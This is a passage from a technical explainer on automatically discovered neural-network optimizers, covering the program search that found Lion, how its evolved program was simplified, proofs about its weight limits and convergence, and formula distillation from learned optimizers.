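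Scores varied a lot between runs because early mutations can lead a population into different parts of the search space. Chen and colleagues therefore started five runs from AdamW. When progress stalled after about 300,000 programs, they restarted from the best program so far, and the score rose further. Shorter searches tend to produce simple variants of AdamW. One of those they print closely resembles AdaGrad and another AdaBelief, both existing hand-written optimizers.

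### Checking programs without running them

Before training a model with a new program, the search analyses the program's text. Chen and colleagues call this abstract execution because the analysis goes through the statements in order but replaces the arrays with simpler objects. The analysis has three uses.

Before running a new program, the search first analyzes it for errors. The analysis represents each variable only by its type and shape, and checks that every function receives arguments it can handle. If the check fails, the search mutates the parent again until it gets a valid program. In preliminary experiments without this filter, the search produced so many invalid programs that it made no progress. Some errors, such as division by zero, appear only when the program runs.

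The analysis also detects duplicates. It gives every input and function a code number, then computes a number for each result from those of the function and its arguments. Two programs that differ only in their variable names or the order of unrelated lines get the same number, so the search reuses the earlier score and skips the training run. Late in the search, this happened for about 89% of new programs, which cut the computation by a factor of roughly ten. The high rate makes sense because the programs contain statements with no effect, and mutating one of these produces a program that behaves exactly like its parent.

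This procedure counts `square(g)` and `g * g` as different because the numbers identify the computation, not its mathematical meaning. The older check by Real and colleagues would count them as the same, because it ran each program for ten training steps and ten validation steps and compared the predictions. However, it could also count two programs as the same when they start to differ only later in training.

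Finally, the analysis finds redundant statements by recording which earlier statements each variable depends on. Take these four lines:

```
1  a = square(g)
2  m = interp(g, m, 0.9)
3  b = sign(m)
4  update = m * lr
```

The update depends on lines 2 and 4, the new `m` depends on line 2, and `v` does not change. Nothing the function returns depends on lines 1 or 3, so both are redundant. Removing redundant lines made programs about three times shorter on average. This use is the most valuable of the three for a reviewer, because it proves that the deleted lines have no effect on any model.

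The analysis looks at one step at a time, so it can miss useless code. For example, it did not remove a useless hyperbolic cosine from the ancestor of Lion. That line stores its result in `m`, which the function returns, so the analysis has to treat it as useful.

Dependency tracking also does not show whether a statement that has an effect helps. Real and colleagues looked for pieces of code that reappeared in independent searches, because evolution was unlikely to produce the same useless piece repeatedly. They then confirmed that each piece helped by removing it from the evolved program, or adding it to a simpler one, and measuring the difference.

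### Proxy tasks and the cost of the search

The search scored each remaining program on a proxy task, a training run small enough to repeat thousands of times. Chen and colleagues used one for images and one for text. The image model had three layers of 96 units and trained for 30,000 steps on a tenth of ImageNet, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The language model had two layers of 128 units and trained for 20,000 steps on passages of 32 tokens. Each run took up to about 20 minutes on one TPU V2, an early Google AI chip. The score was accuracy or predictive quality on held-out data, whereas VeLO's outer training minimised the loss on training data.

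The choice of proxy influences which programs the search finds. According to Chen and colleagues, a proxy with less data tends to produce optimizers that protect better against overfitting, though they give an example and no counts. Real and colleagues give counts for their own searches. When the inner runs had only 80 training examples, 8 out of 30 searches evolved a step that adds random noise inside the model, a known protection against overfitting, compared with none out of 30 when the runs had 800 examples. When the inner runs were allowed ten passes over the data, all 30 searches evolved a learning rate that shrinks during training, compared with 3 out of 30 when they were allowed a hundred.

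On ImageNet, Lion later did best with batches of 4,096 examples, while AdamW did best with 256. The search can't have selected Lion for this strength on large batches, however, because both proxies used batches of 64.

One run used 100 chips for about 72 hours, or 300 chip-days. It generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but trained models with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them. Chen and colleagues put the whole search at about 3,000 chip-days. That equals ten runs, so the round that restarted from the best program probably had five runs, like the first.

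| | Lion search | VeLO outer training |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100 per run, all TPU V2 | 1,000 to 4,000, from three TPU generations |
| Duration | about 3 days per run | about 4 weeks |
| Published total | about 3,000 chip-days | about 4,000 chip-months, or 120,000 chip-days |
| Full-scale runs | about ten | one |

By these totals, VeLO used 40 times as many chip-days as the search that found Lion. The real ratio may be lower, because Metz and colleagues report slightly over 4,000 chips only at peak capacity. At 1,000 chips for a month, the low end of their range, the ratio would be about ten. The two projects also used different chips. Most of VeLO's were idle chips that Google had designed to run finished models, and the small inner tasks used less than 10% of the capacity of the chips' matrix units. A chip-day therefore doesn't represent the same amount of useful work in the two projects.

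The figure for Lion also excludes the later tests on larger tasks and the 50 runs behind the paper's statistics on failed searches, which would have taken 15,000 chip-days at the same size. Searching for programs doesn't always take less compute than meta-learning neural components. Celo2's outer training took 4.5 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of the compute used in the Lion search on any plausible conversion between chips.

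### Meta-overfitting and the funnel

The target tasks for Lion could be more than 10,000 times larger than the proxies and take days on 512 newer chips. A search that tests programs only on the proxies can favor ones that work well there but not on larger tasks. To find out when this happens, Chen and colleagues took programs from successive stages of a run and tested them on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. In one run, performance on the larger task began to fall about 15% of the way through, while the proxy score kept rising. In another run, this happened only at about 90%, and that run reached a better result on the larger task.

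Across 50 runs, about half began to meta-overfit early, and the rest began later, some much later. The later a run began to meta-overfit, the better its best programs did on the larger task. This correlation between runs can't be used to predict which run will last, and neither can the proxy score, which rises whether meta-overfitting starts early or late. The only way to find out is to run larger tests. If the task that is 500 times larger also needs 500 times as much compute, a single test takes up to seven chip-days.

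Chen and colleagues reduced the compute required with a method they call funnel selection. They tested the programs with the best proxy scores on a task ten times larger than the proxy. Only programs that beat the baseline there were then tested on a task a hundred times larger than the proxy. If the proxy takes 20 minutes on one chip and a tenth of 1,000 candidates pass the first test, the funnel takes about 280 chip-days. Testing all 1,000 on the largest task would take about 1,400.

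The funnel rejects any program whose advantage appears only at the larger scale. In the example, its largest task is a hundred times the size of the proxy, but the target tasks can be a hundred times larger again. Choosing the best of many candidates favours lucky ones, so the funnel scores are not good evidence that a program works. That evidence has to come from tasks that were not used in the selection.

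Meta-overfitting also affects neural optimizers. Metz and colleagues noticed it in VeLO after about 17 days of training on the smallest problems, so they moved to larger ones. When some of their evaluation tasks later diverged, they went back to an earlier version of the network and continued with different settings. They describe the process as "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated", and they could run it only once at full scale. The Lion search took little enough compute to repeat, so its team could let some runs fail and choose among the others.

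### Optimizers outside the language

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their language favours optimizers like those already in use and lacks the functions needed for advanced second-order methods. These methods use curvature, meaning how the gradient changes as the weights change. Shampoo, for instance, builds matrices from a layer's gradients and multiplies the update by roots of their inverses, so the step for one weight depends on how its gradient varies with those of other weights in the layer.

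No program in the search could do this, because every function on the list either treats the entries of an array one by one or uses the whole array to compute a single number, such as a norm. None multiplies two matrices or inverts one. If the entries of a weight matrix, its gradients and its stored history were all shuffled in the same way, any program in this language would return the same updates in shuffled order, so it cannot use a weight's row or column position. The search could not have found Muon for the same reason.

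A program could still make a crude estimate of the curvature for each weight separately by storing the previous gradient in `m` and the previous weight in `v`, then dividing the change in gradient by the change in weight. This estimate would not capture how the weights interact.

A longer search would not have changed this. The language used by Real and colleagues had a similar limit. Its programs processed one example at a time, so the search could not discover batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales values using the statistics of a whole batch. A search's failure to find a type of optimizer is therefore evidence against that type only if the language could express it, which a reviewer can check from the function list before the search is run.

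## How the found program was reduced to Lion, and what could be proved about it

The search at Google produced a program of 21 assignments, which Chen and colleagues print as Program 8. They shortened it to Program 4, which has 12 assignments, and then to Lion, which has six. With each edit, they assumed that the shorter program would train models at least as well as the longer one. Algebra is enough to prove this for some of the edits, but the others depend on a test or on a rounded number.

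Program 8 appears below, with its constants rounded to six decimals and a note on what happened to each line. The function `clip(x, c)` shrinks the array `x` when its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds `c`.

```
 1  g = clip(g, lr)             # removed after a test
 2  m = clip(m, lr)             # no effect
 3  v845 = sqrt(0.627063)       # no effect
 4  v968 = sign(v)              # no effect
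 5  v968 = v - v                # no effect
 6  g = arcsin(g)               # removed after a test
 7  m = interp(g, v, 0.900000)  # kept
 8  v1 = m * m                  # part of sign(m)
 9  v = interp(g, m, 1.109133)  # kept in altered form
10  v845 = tanh(v845)           # no effect
11  lr = lr * 0.000217          # now a user setting
12  update = m * lr             # part of sign(m)
13  v1 = sqrt(v1)               # part of sign(m)
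14  update = update / v1        # part of sign(m)
15  wd = lr * 0.460198          # now a user setting
16  v1 = square(v1)             # no effect
17  wd = wd * w                 # kept
18  m = cosh(update)            # overwritten at the next step
19  lr = tan(1.457220)          # no effect
20  update = update + wd        # kept
21  lr = cos(v845)              # no effect
    return update, m, v
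```

### Edits that algebra can justify

Eight of the 21 lines have no effect on anything the function returns, and the dependency tracking described earlier finds them automatically. Line 4 could mislead a reader in a hurry. It contains the program's only call to `sign`, and Lion is short for "evolved sign momentum", but the next line overwrites the result. The sign that matters comes from lines 8, 12, 13 and 14, which divide $m$ by the square root of its own square:

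$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2}} = \frac{m}{|m|} = \mathrm{sign}(m)$$

The one exception is $m = 0$, where the left side is zero divided by zero. This can happen to a weight that has never had a gradient, such as one for a word that has not yet appeared in training. Lion's `sign` returns 0 there, so the weight only decays, while the raw program would produce an invalid number unless the software guards the division.

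Deleting the eight lines leaves 13, one more than Program 4 has. Chen and colleagues describe Program 4 as Program 8 without its redundant statements and with some variables renamed, but Program 4 also groups the arithmetic differently. Program 8 multiplies the sign and the weight decay by the learning rate separately, while Program 4 adds them first and multiplies once, which produces the same update.

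Showing that the hyperbolic cosine in line 18 can be removed requires looking at two training steps, because the function returns the cosine's result as `m`. At the next step, line 2 reads the old `m`, but line 7 overwrites `m` before anything else uses it. Once line 2 is removed, nothing reads the old `m`. The regrouping in Program 4 even changes the value that the cosine stores, from almost exactly 1 to about 1.5 for a weight near zero, without affecting training. Removing line 18 also frees one of the two arrays that AdamW needs, so Lion stores a single number per weight.

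### Edits that depend on tests

Chen and colleagues also removed statements that affect the output but seem to make little difference. A search can do part of this work if it only deletes or alters statements and stops inserting new ones. The researchers dropped the clip and the arcsine because they saw no loss of quality without them, but they don't name the tasks or give figures for this comparison.

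Algebra is almost enough to justify removing the arcsine. Line 1 first clips the norm of the whole gradient to at most `lr`, which here is the value of the learning-rate schedule. If the schedule never exceeds 1, then in a model with a million weights and equal gradients, each entry is at most 0.001, and the arcsine changes it by about one part in six million. The arcsine could stretch an entry noticeably only if a few weights had nearly all of the gradient. However, the order of the edits matters, since the arcsine is undefined for inputs above 1 and removing the clip alone could break the program.

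Removing the clip is harder to justify. The clip shrinks large gradients more than small ones before they enter the running average, so it can change the sign of the result, whereas shrinking every gradient by the same factor would not. Suppose that ordinary batches have gradients right at the limit and one unusual batch has a gradient 50 times as large. The clip makes the unusual batch count as much as any other, but without it that batch counts as much as 50 ordinary ones and may affect the direction of many later steps. Only experiments can show whether this matters, and the published account describes them in a single sentence.

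Lines 11 and 15 changed in a different way. The search had fixed the learning rate at 0.000217 times the schedule and the weight decay at 0.46. Lion lets the user set both, so `lr` in Lion means the full learning rate, not just the schedule. Copying the old clip line back into Lion unchanged would limit the gradient's norm to something like 0.0001 instead of 1.

### A constant that changed when rounded

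Program 8 updates its running average in two stages, and Lion does so in one. Write $a$ for the constant in line 7 and $b$ for the one in line 9. Since `interp(x, y, a)` computes $(1-a)x + ay$, the two lines are

$$m_t = (1-a)\,g_t + a\,v_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = (1-b)\,g_t + b\,m_t$$

Substituting the left equation into the right one gives

$$v_t = (1-ab)\,g_t + ab\,v_{t-1}$$

This is an ordinary running average with decay $ab$, so replacing two stages with one is exact. The error comes from the value used for the decay. Chen and colleagues write that constants of about 0.9 and 1.1 are equivalent to one of about 0.99, and they publish Lion with 0.99. They do not give the product of the unrounded constants, but it can be calculated from Program 8. The memory in this table is $1/(1-ab)$, roughly the number of recent steps the average covers.

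| Constants used | $a$ | $b$ | Decay $ab$ | Memory in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 8 | 0.89999998 | 1.109133 | 0.99822 | 562 |
| Program 4, as printed | 0.899 | 1.109 | 0.99699 | 332 |
| Published Lion | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 100 |

A change of less than 1% in $b$ cuts the memory by more than 80%, because the memory depends on the small gap between $ab$ and 1. Suppose a weight's gradient has been +1 for a very long time and then switches permanently to −1. Published Lion keeps moving the weight in the old direction for about 60 steps, while Program 8 would do so for about 330.

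The benchmark results for Lion are still valid, because Chen and colleagues ran Lion with the published constants. But the program that the search scored on the proxy tasks, and that succeeded in the funnel of larger tests, was a different one with more than five times the memory. Chen and colleagues say the search discovered both of Lion's defaults, which is accurate for 0.9 but not for 0.99.

The paper reports no run that compares 0.99 with 0.9982, so it is unclear whether the rounding helped or hurt. The language-model runs used 0.98, which is further still from the search's value, and the paper reports that a shorter memory makes training more stable. Batch size may partly explain the shorter memory. The proxy tasks used 64 examples per step, so a memory of 562 steps covers about 36,000 examples. With batches of 4,096, a memory of 100 steps covers about 410,000.

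### Lion's rule

For a weight $\theta$ with gradient $g$, published Lion computes

$$c_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\,\theta_t\big), \qquad m_t = 0.99\,m_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t$$

and the same rule as code is

```
c = interp(g, m, 0.9)
c = sign(c)
m = interp(g, m, 0.99)
wd = w * lam
update = c + wd
update = update * lr
```

Apart from weight decay, each step moves every weight up or down by exactly the learning rate, unless $c$ is zero. AdamW's moves are usually smaller, so Lion needs a lower learning rate, and a higher $\lambda$ to keep the same amount of decay. Chen and colleagues list three pairs of settings that compare Lion with AdamW or a similar optimizer. In all three, Lion's learning rate is a tenth of the other optimizer's and its $\lambda$ is ten times as high.

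The table below repeats the earlier AdamW example with these adjustments. The weight starts at 0.5, the gradients are again 0.2 and −0.1, the learning rate is 0.0001 and $\lambda$ is 1.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient $g$ | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Mix $c$ | 0.02 | −0.0082 |
| $\mathrm{sign}(c)$ | 1 | −1 |
| Subtracted for the sign | 0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| Subtracted for weight decay | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
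| New weight | 0.49985 | 0.49990 |
| New average $m$ | 0.002 | 0.00098 |

On the second step Lion raises the weight, whereas AdamW lowered it, because Lion's average starts at zero and has no bias correction. Chen and colleagues explain that Lion doesn't need one because it would not change the direction of the update. That is true of a correction that rescales $c$ as a whole, but not of one applied to the stored average before it is mixed with the current gradient. Dividing the stored average of 0.002 by 0.01 would restore it to 0.2, $c$ would be 0.17, and the weight would go down. In published Lion, the current gradient outweighs all the earlier ones together for roughly the first dozen steps, though the effect soon fades.

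### The test of two momentum factors

Lion uses a factor of 0.9 to compute the update direction and 0.99 to update its momentum, so the current gradient counts about 11 times as much as the one before it. Older gradients fade slowly. With the constants of Program 8, the ratio between the current gradient and the previous one would be about 62.

To test whether both factors are necessary, Chen and colleagues trained image models with a simpler rule that takes the sign of one ordinary running average. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay of every optimizer. These are the ImageNet accuracies for two sizes of a vision transformer, an image model built like a language model:

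| Optimizer | ViT-S/16 (22 million weights) | ViT-B/16 (87 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of one average, decay 0.9 | 78.23% | 79.54% |
| Sign of one average, decay 0.99 | 78.19% | 79.90% |
| AdamW | 78.89% | 80.12% |
| Lion, both factors | 79.46% | 80.77% |

Lion also did best in a similar test on language models of three sizes. Chen and colleagues say that the simpler rules did worse than all five hand-written optimizers in the comparison. That is true for the smaller image model, but on the larger one the version with 0.99 narrowly beat AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, which scored 79.85%. The second factor still adds about one point of accuracy on both models. The test does not show that 0.99 is the best value for that factor.

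### A limit on every weight

In October 2023, Lizhang Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*, published an analysis of what Lion's weight decay does. Lizhang Chen was not part of the Google team. The central result is that Lion confines each weight to the range from $-1/\lambda$ to $1/\lambda$. For a weight that starts inside this range, the proof takes two lines. Collect the terms in Lion's rule that contain the weight:

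$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(c_t)$$

Now assume that $\eta\lambda$ is at most 1 and that the weight is within $1/\lambda$ of zero. The sign is never larger than 1 in size, so

$$|\theta_{t+1}| \le (1-\eta\lambda)\,\frac{1}{\lambda} + \eta = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

For ViT-B/16 with strong data augmentation, the Google team used $\lambda = 10$ and a learning rate of 0.0001. Their product, 0.001, is far below 1, so a weight that starts within 0.1 of zero can never leave that range.

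Each step can also be seen as a weighted average. With these settings, the new weight is 99.9% of the old weight plus 0.1% of either 0.1 or −0.1, so a weight that starts between −0.1 and 0.1 stays in that range.

The argument does not depend on the gradients, the data or the momentum constants, so it holds even for a corrupted batch, as long as the gradients are valid numbers. It also holds when the learning rate changes during the run, and it applies to Program 8, whose decay of 0.46 gives a limit of about 2.17. A reviewer who requires that no weight exceed 0.1 can confirm that Lion meets this requirement by checking two settings, the starting weights, and that the code applies decay to every weight, since an exempt weight has no such limit.

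The same algebra also gives a limit for AdamW's weights. AdamW's largest step is about 7.3 learning rates, as shown earlier, so its weights stay within $7.3/\lambda$. On the same ViT-B/16 task, the Google team used $\lambda = 1$ for AdamW, which gives a limit of 7.3, compared with 0.1 for Lion. Lion's limit is much tighter and easier to prove.

If a weight starts outside the range, its distance from the range shrinks by at least the fraction $\eta\lambda$ at every step. If that fraction is 0.001, the distance halves within about 700 steps. Lizhang Chen and colleagues checked this on ResNet-18, an image model, with $\lambda = 10$, and found every weight inside the range after about 200 steps. They also tracked the largest weights in a vision transformer and in GPT-2, a language model, and these behaved as the theory predicts.

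### The problem that Lion solves

A limit on the weights doesn't show that Lion finds good weights within it. Lizhang Chen and colleagues therefore also showed that an idealised version of Lion, with infinitely small steps, works towards the solution of

$$\min_\theta f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\theta_i| \le \frac{1}{\lambda} \ \text{for every weight } i$$

where $f$ is the loss. A weight at rest shows why this is plausible. If it lies strictly inside the range, the upward and downward moves have to balance, apart from a small correction for decay, and this requires a gradient that hovers around zero. If it lies at the limit, the gradient can keep pushing it outwards while the decay holds it in place.

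This differs from the usual account of weight decay as a steady pull towards zero. In the paper's two-variable example, the loss is $(x_1 - 1.5)^2 + x_2^2$, which has its minimum at $x_1 = 1.5$ and $x_2 = 0$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the limit is 2, so Lion can reach the minimum and the decay does not raise the final loss. With $\lambda = 1.5$ the limit is 0.667, and the lowest loss Lion can reach is $(1.5 - 0.667)^2 \approx 0.69$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the final training loss began to rise only when $\lambda$ exceeded about 0.56. A tighter limit may still be worthwhile because it can make the model more stable or more accurate on new data.

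The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can only fall or stay level as training proceeds. Up to constants, and for weights within the limit, it is

$$H = f(\theta) + \kappa \sum_i \big(|m_i| - \lambda\,\theta_i\, m_i\big)$$

where $\kappa$ is a non-negative constant that depends on the settings, and $m$ follows the negative of the gradient. Each term in the sum is at least zero because $\lambda\theta_i$ is never larger than 1 in size. The loss can therefore rise for a while during training if the sum falls by enough to make up for it. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) makes the same point about a wider family of optimizers that includes Lion.

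The result is weaker for real training, which takes steps of finite size. Lizhang Chen and colleagues prove that Lion approaches a solution up to an error proportional to the learning rate, but their theorem assumes exact gradients instead of estimates from batches.

Their proof covers a whole family, which they call Lion-$\mathcal{K}$, whose members replace the sign with another function. Each function corresponds to a different limit or penalty on the weights. For instance, ignoring the small entries of $c$ adds a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. In their experiments, the original sign function did best on a vision transformer and on GPT-2, but the order reversed on ResNet-50, an older type of image model. They connect this with the search, which had scored its candidates on transformers.

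Muon, which evens out the update to a weight matrix, also belongs to the family. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* uses the earlier results to show that Muon with weight decay limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. People could thus generalise from the short program found by the search to an optimizer outside the search's language.

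### How fast Lion converges

Chen and colleagues at Google give no proof that Lion ends up anywhere useful. Dong, Li and Lin (2024), in *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION*, consider the lack of a known convergence rate a serious obstacle to using it in safety-critical or regulated settings. They assume that the gradient changes smoothly and that batches give unbiased gradient estimates with limited noise. For $d$ weights and $K$ steps, they prove

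$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{d} \big(|g_i^k| + \lambda\,\theta_i^k g_i^k\big)\Big] \le \frac{15\sqrt{d}}{K^{1/4}}\,\big(\sigma^2 L\,\Delta\big)^{1/4}$$

Here $g_i^k$ is the true gradient for weight $i$ at step $k$, $\sigma^2$ limits the noise, $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change and $\Delta$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one. A term on the left is zero only in the two resting states described above, where the gradient is zero or the weight is at its limit with the gradient pushing it outwards. Because of the power of $1/4$, halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps.

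Dong and colleagues also prove that when $\eta\lambda$ is at most $1/(2K)$ and the weights start within half the limit, Lion approaches a minimum or other flat point of the loss, as if the weights had no limit. They do not compare this condition with settings used in practice. The next table does so for the Google team's published settings, treating the peak learning rate as constant.

| Run | $\eta$ | $\lambda$ | Limit on each weight | Longest run covered | Length of actual run |
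|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, strong augmentation | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.1 | 500 steps | about 94,000 |
| Image generation | 0.00003 | 0.1 | 10 | about 167,000 steps | at least 440,000 |
| Language model, 7.5 billion weights | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 500,000 steps | about 100,000 |

Only the language model meets the condition on run length. Its limit of 100 is so loose that it probably has no practical effect. The unconstrained theorem doesn't apply to the image classifier, so a reviewer should describe Lion there as solving the constrained problem.

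Jiang and Zhang (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings*, prove the same rate for the unconstrained problem under the same condition on $\eta\lambda$. They present this as an advance because their proof does not assume, as earlier work did, that the loss grows without limit as the weights grow. It instead requires every weight to start within one learning rate of zero. At a learning rate of 0.0001, that requirement excludes the starting weights of ordinary networks.

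Their theorem also requires $1-\beta_1 \le \sqrt{1-\beta_2}$, where $\beta_1$ is the factor for the direction and $\beta_2$ the factor for the memory. Published Lion only just satisfies this condition, with both sides equal to 0.1, but Program 8 fails it because its right-hand side is about 0.042. The rounding therefore affects whether the theorem applies, as well as how the program trains.

Both analyses start the running average at the first gradient, whereas the published algorithm starts it at zero. In the two-step example, starting at the first gradient would lower the weight on the second step instead of raising it. The difference shrinks as the run goes on, but the algorithm in the theorems is again slightly different from the one in the code.

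More recent work weakens the assumption about noise. Gradients in language-model training sometimes include extreme values, and the variance of such noise may be infinite. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) appears to give the first guarantee for Lion in this case. According to *Open Problem* (2026), sign-based optimizers reach a rate of $T^{-(p-1)/(3p-2)}$ over $T$ steps, where $p$ is between 1 and 2 and is lower for noise with more extreme values. The rate is the usual $T^{-1/4}$ at $p = 2$ and slows to $T^{-1/5}$ at $p = 1.5$, where halving the bound takes 32 times as many steps.

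*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* also relaxes the condition on weight decay to $\lambda \le (1-2^{-1/T})/\eta$. For the image classifier in the table, the proof then covers runs of up to about 690 steps, rather than 500.

### Where the theory and the experiments disagree

The convergence rates do not explain why Lion trains well, because plain gradient descent has the same rate but did much worse in Dong and colleagues' experiments. After 50,000 steps with the smallest GPT-2 model, the logarithm of the perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 7.89 for gradient descent and 3.28 for Lion, which had already reached 3.66 after 10,000 steps. The two rates are also stated for different quantities. Lion's is for the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and gradient descent's is for the gradient's Euclidean norm. Dong and colleagues show that the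 rates are comparable if the sum is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the norm, and they found a ratio of that order in the models they trained.

The theory is even less helpful on the two momentum factors. To get the bound shown above, Dong and colleagues set the two factors equal, which turns Lion into the simpler rule that did worse in Google's test. Their general bound contains a noise term proportional to

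$$\frac{|\beta_1-\beta_2| + 1 - \beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}$$

This is 1.9 for published Lion and 0.1 for the simpler rule with a decay of 0.99, and the other terms are the same for both. Lion thus has the weaker guarantee, although it did better in the experiments. This is possible because an upper bound can be far above what really happens, so minimising this bound is a poor way to choose the two factors. The guarantee for extreme noise doesn't reflect Lion's advantage either, since it gives the same rate for Lion as for a single factor.

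It is also unknown whether AdamW has the same guarantee under extreme noise. *Open Problem* points out that if it does, any practical advantage of Lion must come from something that classical convergence theory does not capture. If it doesn't, the difference in guarantees could help explain why AdamW sometimes performs worse than Lion.

Chen and colleagues at Google suggest that the sign operation adds noise, which may help the model on new data. As evidence, they report that a vision transformer trained with Lion had a higher training loss than one trained with AdamW (0.75 against 0.61) but was about two percentage points more accurate on held-out images. Lizhang Chen and colleagues note in general terms that a tight limit on the weights could produce the same pattern, so this result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

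It is also unclear why a random search found a program with so much theory behind it. Lizhang Chen and colleagues found their Lyapunov function by working backwards from known inequalities "with some guesswork", and have no intuitive derivation of it. They suggest that the search language may make sound algorithms likely, or that the result may be a coincidence. Program 5, which the Google team also published from its searches, counts against the first explanation. It replaces the fixed $\lambda$ with the dot product of the gradient and the weights. When that product is negative, the line that should shrink the weights makes them grow, so the proof of Lion's limit does not apply to it.

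## Two other routes to a readable rule: distillation and language-model proposals

Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggested fitting formulas to a trained optimizer. This method, symbolic distillation, requires an existing trained network because the formula has to imitate the network's outputs, but it doesn't require training a model to score each candidate formula. Researchers can record what the network does and then solve a regression problem.

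A language model can also write the rule. This route needs a training run to score each proposal and, in most systems, a decent program to start from, but it doesn't need a trained network. Each run of the Lion search trained models with more than 20,000 programs. Language-model searches usually score only tens, so they are practical when each score takes a lot of compute.

### From a trained optimizer to a formula

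Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, distilled several recurrent optimizers in four steps:

1. They trained the optimizer in the usual way on a small problem, which took 3 to 10 minutes on one GPU.
2. They ran it and recorded about 5,000 samples of its inputs and outputs. Each sample covered the latest 20 steps, because a formula has no internal state in which to store earlier ones.
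3. They evolved a population of formulas built from 13 operations, such as division, square roots and tanh, and kept those that best matched the recorded outputs. This took about five hours on an ordinary processor.
4. They kept the shape of the best formula, made its constants trainable and tuned them on a larger task.

The 20-step window restricts which rules a formula can express. The last 20 gradients hold 88% of the weight in a running average with decay 0.9, but only 2% with Adam's 0.999. A formula limited to those gradients could not reproduce Lion either, since more than 80% of the weight in Lion's stored average comes from older steps. Zheng and colleagues got their best results with optimizers that received running averages as inputs, so people had already written the part of the rule that carries information forward from earlier steps.

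The formula they used on larger tasks is

$$\Delta\theta_t = -\sum_{x}\sum_{\tau=0}^{L} W_{x,\tau}\;\gamma\tanh\!\left(\frac{x_{t-\tau}}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $x$ runs over three inputs computed from the gradient, two of them close to Adam's update, and $W$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. Since tanh never exceeds 1 in size, no weight can move by more than $|\gamma|$ times the sum of the absolute values of $W$ in one step. The analysis by Maheswaranathan and colleagues could not supply such a cap for a recurrent network. However, the cap applies to the formula and says nothing about the network it imitates.

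### How closely the formula follows the network

For a filter that keeps or drops documents, fidelity is the share of cases where the rules and the network make the same decision. An optimizer outputs numbers, so Zheng and colleagues used $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a formula no better than always guessing the average output. The formula above scored 0.88, which means its typical error was about 35% of the standard deviation of the network's output. That is a large error for a rule meant to replace the network.

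Other optimizers gave very different scores. The design of Andrychowicz and colleagues, which takes raw gradients as input, reached only 0.46 to 0.54, while designs with Adam-like inputs reached 0.93 or 0.94. The same method scored only 0.25 to 0.31 on Adam itself, although Adam is a short formula, but it scored 0.89 in a separate check with gradients from a larger model. A low score can therefore result from a failed regression rather than a complicated rule in the network.

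Distillation also worsened performance somewhat. On a small digit-recognition model, all six formulas ended with a higher loss than the networks they came from, though most of the gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. The gap was widest for a version of the Andrychowicz design with improved training, where the network's loss was 0.19 and the formula's was 0.33. The best network had a loss of 0.08, and its formula had a loss of 0.09.

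Allowing longer formulas doesn't solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues scored each formula's complexity by its operations and inputs. On an image task with ten classes, accuracy was 93.5% at a complexity of 10 and 95.4% at 100, but fell to 12.0% at 200, barely better than guessing.

The shape of the formula may also depend on the training problem. The Andrychowicz design produced three quite different formulas when trained on three problems. Before tuning, they reached 13%, 70% and 83% on that image task. The best design, which had richer inputs, produced the same shape each time.

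Readers also need to check how the symbols are defined. One of the three formulas raises a function of the gradient to the power 2.2, which in ordinary algebra has no real value for negative gradients. Zheng and colleagues redefined powers and square roots to keep the sign of their input. A reader who assumes the square root in that formula is positive would conclude that two negative gradients in a row slow the weight down, but under the redefinition they speed it up.

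### Results on larger models

A recurrent optimizer keeps its own state for every weight it trains, and its outer training must store long sequences of steps. The formula needs far less memory. Zheng and colleagues tuned its constants on ResNet-50, an image model with 23.5 million weights, using under 30 GB of GPU memory. They left the recurrent optimizers out of the larger tests because of their memory use, so we don't know how much performance the formula lost relative to them at this size.

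The formula reached 95.40% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, against 95.31% for the best of twelve settings of gradient descent. It also won narrowly on MobileNetV2, a smaller image model, with 75.22% against 74.90% on CIFAR-100, a similar test with 100 classes. On ResNet-152 it lost to gradient descent by 78.07% to 80.26%, although the paper's introduction claims state-of-the-art performance on that model. Some of the Adam runs in these comparisons scored no better than guessing (10% with ten classes or 1% with a hundred), so beating them is not evidence that the formula works well.

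Tuning the constants also changed the formulas' performance on ResNet-50. The three formulas from the best design scored between 91.3% and 94.4% before tuning and about 95.4% afterwards. The $R^2$ of 0.88 describes the formula before tuning, so a reviewer would have to assess the tuned version as a new optimizer whose shape came from a network.

### OPTScientist and its typed language

Language models often propose optimizers as ordinary Python code, which may crash or be hard to follow. *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attributes these faults to searches over unrestricted code and cites Mitchell Marfinetz's *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) as an example. It also cites Celo there, which is a neural network, so the citation is weak evidence about Marfinetz's method.

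Their own system makes the language model write in a small typed language. With its variables renamed, a simplified Muon in that language is

```
meta kind = Mat2D
hparam b = 0.95
state avg = b * avg + (1 - b) * grad
update = polar(avg)
```

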